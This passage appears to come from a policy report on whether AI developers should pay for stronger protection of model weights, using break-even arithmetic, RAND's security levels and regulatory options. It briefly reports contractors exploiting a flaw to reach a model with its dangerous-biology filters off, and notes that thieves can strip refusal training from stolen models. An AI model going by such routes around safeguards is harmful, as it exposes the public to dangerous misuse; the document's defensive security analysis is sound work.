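### How likely a theft is

Bengio and colleagues wrote that no theft of a leading model's weights was publicly known as of December 2025, and no developer appears to have confirmed one in the year since. (The earlier leaks at Meta and Mistral involved copies that the companies had already shared with outsiders.)

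This record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If five developers each faced a 4% chance of theft per year, there would be a 54% chance that none of them suffered a theft in three years. Thefts can also stay secret. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by top state actors they knew of had never become public. If only one theft in five becomes public, then even at a 20% yearly risk, there would be a 54% chance of no publicly known thefts from those five developers in three years.

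The past may also be a poor guide because attacks are getting easier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, finds that attackers who use AI can work faster and with fewer resources. So the developer will have to rely on expert judgement, and should ask experts for a range rather than a single estimate. It should also ask them about the risk over a whole year of attempts, since a defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 will probably fail at least once in a hundred attempts.

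People have used a leading model without permission and without stealing its weights, a kind of misuse that a budget covering only the weights would leave out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key for Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key also worked for Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the model.

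### A measure that costs $150 million a year

Suppose a measure costs $150 million a year and cuts the annual chance that a thief copies the weights from 4% to 2%. Suppose also that a theft would cost the developer $3 billion in lost profit, as it would if the developer's lead were worth $1 billion a month at first and faded evenly to nothing over six months.

The measure saves 2% of $3 billion, or $60 million a year, so it fails the test. If a theft would also do $10 billion of harm to other people, the measure saves 2% of $13 billion, or $260 million, and passes. The break-even loss is the cost divided by the cut in probability:

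$150 million / 0.02 = $7.5 billion

The directors therefore only have to decide whether the external harm would be more than $4.5 billion, which is the break-even loss minus the company's own loss. They don't have to agree on whether it would be $10 billion or $40 billion.

The table tests each input in turn, with the others at their original values.

| Input | Original value | Plausible range | Yearly saving over that range | Value at which the measure breaks even |
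|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft without the measure | 4% | 1% to 10% | $65 million to $650 million | 2.3% |
| Share of that chance removed | 50% | 20% to 70% | $104 million to $364 million | 29% |
| Private loss | $3 billion | $1 billion to $5 billion | $220 million to $300 million | None |
| External harm | $10 billion | $1 billion to $50 billion | $80 million to $1.06 billion | $4.5 billion |

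The private loss is probably the easiest of the four to estimate, but a better estimate would not change this decision, because with $10 billion of external harm the measure would pass even if the developer itself lost nothing. The directors would do better to find out how much the measure reduces the risk, for example by hiring people to attack the system before and after a trial.

This calculation assumes the measure works equally well against every thief. Suppose criminals account for three points of the 4% risk and would do $2 billion of external harm on average, while states account for one point and would do $34 billion. The overall average is still $10 billion. If the measure stops only criminals, each theft it prevents would have done an average of $5 billion of harm, including the developer's loss. The expected saving is then $100 million, which is less than the measure costs. Another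 measure at the same cost might only cut the risk from states, from 1% to 0.5%. The developer should prefer this one because it would save $185 million, even though it removes a quarter as much risk.

### Harm from a stolen model

A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's monitoring. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group on AI security, says that thieves can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). The developer can estimate the harm to others by multiplying the chance that somebody uses the stolen model for a serious attack by the extra damage the model makes possible.

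For example, if preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, an attack that killed 10,000 people would do $100 billion of harm. If a theft has a 10% chance of leading to such an attack, the average harm from a theft is $10 billion. The $150 million measure is worth buying if the chance of an attack after a theft is above 4.5%.

The developer should count only the damage that attackers couldn't have done without the stolen model. If they could have done 60% of a $10 billion harm with a free model, the theft adds $4 billion and the measure isn't worth its cost. Open-weight models usually catch up within months, so the external harm from a theft should shrink as the model ages, much as its commercial value does. But the newest model may have a dangerous capability that no other model has, so the developer should re-estimate the harm for each model.

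Some harm is unrelated to the developer's sales. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports a US National Security Agency warning that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten the encryption that protects other people's data. If a thief copied such a discovery, the developer might not lose a single customer. A file describing the discovery would also be far smaller than a set of weights, and so easier to steal.

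The benefit to a rival state is harder to put in dollars. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside the company. Nobody can say with much confidence what it would cost everyone else if a state used a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, but the directors may still be able to agree that the cost is above $4.5 billion.

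### RAND's five levels

RAND's security levels help with step 5 because they match each group of measures to the attackers it should stop. RAND drew up the levels after interviewing 32 experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, and reviews by outsiders |
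| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete isolation of weights, except those in use by customers |

SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND describes the first four levels as "likely" to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5.

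Thiergart and colleagues imagine attackers at the top level having the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND points out that states reuse their tools, so one more operation costs them much less than building the tools did. A developer that compared the value of its weights with the attacker's whole budget would therefore be too quick to conclude that nobody would bother to steal them.

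Experts broadly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, differed over the details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 defences were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Both beliefs lead to the same budget, because under either one, spending more than SL3 requires would not reduce the risk. The top two levels are worth paying for only if SL3 defences are not enough and stronger ones would seriously hinder attackers.

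### What the higher levels cost

RAND gives no prices, but says that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. Much of that money would presumably buy the buildings and chips that any large data centre needs, so the estimate overstates the cost of the security itself.

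Suppose security accounted for a tenth of the cost of a $30 billion facility. Spread over five years, this $3 billion would cost the developer $600 million a year. Even if the facility removed the entire 4% risk of theft, it would be worth building only if a theft caused more than $15 billion in harm.

Delaying a data centre to add security measures may cost more than building them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. The estimate is mainly concerned with slow permits and grid connections, but a slow security review would have the same effect. If the cost rises in proportion to size and time, a one-month delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $420 million.

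Security can also slow research every day after the site opens. Thiergart says that the extreme separation of information typical of government programmes would reduce productivity at an AI company too much to be practical. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the slowdown. Brundage mentions 50% as a hypothetical that no company could accept, and adds that most measures have much smaller effects.

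Even a small slowdown in research can make a protection measure cost more than it saves. If each month of delay costs the developer $1 billion, slowing research by 1% for a year costs $120 million. This would raise the total cost of the $150 million measure to $270 million, more than the $260 million it saves. A developer that left the slowdown out of step 5 would buy too much protection, so it should measure the slowdown by timing its researchers' work during a trial.

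SL5 also restricts what a developer can do. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the developer would have to cut the network off from the outside world and keep each group of machines that can read the weights in one building. It would also have to move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can now build SL5 data centres with proven technology, but only for running finished models, not for training new ones. Because such a centre would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

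### How secure developers are now

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If so, the companies can stop most criminals but not skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

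Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. An outsider can easily miss a company's undisclosed defences, and can also miss its weaknesses. But Anthropic had said something similar in August. According to Faisal, Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better. The report treats sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. Anthropic added that no other leading developer met that standard either, and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

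In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, and that a few might have started work on SL4. The level reported eighteen months later was about the same, although different people made the two judgements. Models had become much more capable in the meantime, so a theft would probably do more harm.

For a developer at this stage, the next spending priority is the remaining SL3 measures. RAND recommends making one security level work well before spending much on the next, except on measures that take years to prepare.

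Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that stronger security would involve isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These steps could slow the development of new models.

### Laws, liability, audits and public money

In the example, the developer saves $90 million a year by refusing a measure that would save outsiders $200 million. Nevo thinks competition makes this underinvestment worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals do not. A government that wants the developer to buy the measure has to make refusing it more expensive, or the measure itself cheaper, by at least $90 million a year.

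The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $900 million, so a 10% yearly chance of the full fine would be enough to change its decision on protection.

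A voluntary code of practice adds detail to the Act. Developers that sign it must state which kinds of attacker their security should stop and report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it. The code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from such a model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below $90 million, so the law probably works mainly through publicity. Neither law requires developers to reach a specific RAND level.

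**Liability.** If courts made the developer pay for harm done with its stolen model, the developer would buy the measure once it expected to pay at least 45% of the $10 billion. But victims would have to discover the theft, trace the attack to the stolen model, and persuade a court to hold the developer liable as well as the criminals. If they succeeded 30% of the time, the measure would save the developer $120 million a year, which is not enough to justify buying it.

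Outside audits make the other remedies work better. A regulator can hardly judge whether a developer's security is adequate from the developer's word alone, and the dispute over the December reviews shows how hard it is to assess a company from outside. Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh among the priorities they considered. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research group IAPS, argues that a common standard would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. If customers paid more for proven security, or insurers charged less, part of the $90 million gap would close without a subsidy.

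Public funding can close the gap directly. With a subsidy of $90 million a year, the developer would buy the measure, and outsiders would save more than twice that amount. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. Nevo proposes that the American government pay for small pilot facilities first and then for full-scale ones, which it would own. Thiergart suggests rewarding secure companies with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

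A government doing this calculation should not count all of the developer's $3 billion loss, because some of that money would go to other companies, or to customers who pay lower prices after the theft. In the example this makes no difference, because the external harm alone justifies spending up to $200 million a year.

### Whether more protection is worth the delay

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think developers can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. They have serious arguments. Attackers need to succeed only once. The leading developers are only months ahead of their rivals, and researchers who dislike strict rules can move to a competitor. A valuable idea may fit in a sentence, so employees can take it with them however well the company secures its computers.

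This disagreement depends on how likely theft is. Suppose the directors care only about keeping a six-month lead, and a theft would end it. Cutting the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points preserves 0.12 months of lead on average, which is 1% of a year. A measure that does this but slows research by more than 1% would lose more of the lead than it saves. Removing the entire 4% risk would justify a slowdown of only 2%, but if the yearly chance of theft were 50%, removing it would justify a slowdown of 25%. People who think states are very likely to steal the weights and people who think it improbable can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on how much security slows research.

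The calculation leaves out harm to the public, which is the main reason for protecting the most dangerous models. It also treats the slowdown as fixed, while Brundage's reply is largely about reducing it. He would concentrate on protecting weights and accept that many ideas will leak. Weights are very large files, and almost nobody, including researchers, needs to read them directly. A developer can therefore let people use a model while limiting how fast data can leave its facilities.

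Suppose a group of machines produces 10,000 tokens a second, or about 3.5 gigabytes of text a day at roughly four bytes per token. If the hardware limited outgoing data to that rate, a thief who controlled the whole connection would need about four years to extract a five-terabyte file. Even with ten such groups, the theft would take almost five months, by which time the model would have lost much of its lead. Some experts RAND interviewed considered this kind of limit incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

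Brundage also argues that costs can fall if companies share designs for secure systems and governments pay for research that helps all of them. He wants this level of security only for the few models that need it. The doomers' argument is a weak one against guarding a single set of weights, though they are probably right about a company that tries to protect everything at once by itself.

A developer can also prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues therefore start with buildings, hardware and other things a company cannot add at short notice. With a $300 million preparation cost and a one-in-five chance of needing SL5, a developer should prepare if being ready would be worth more than $1.5 billion when the need arose. If each month of delay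 costs $1 billion, being ready would have to prevent more than six weeks of delay.
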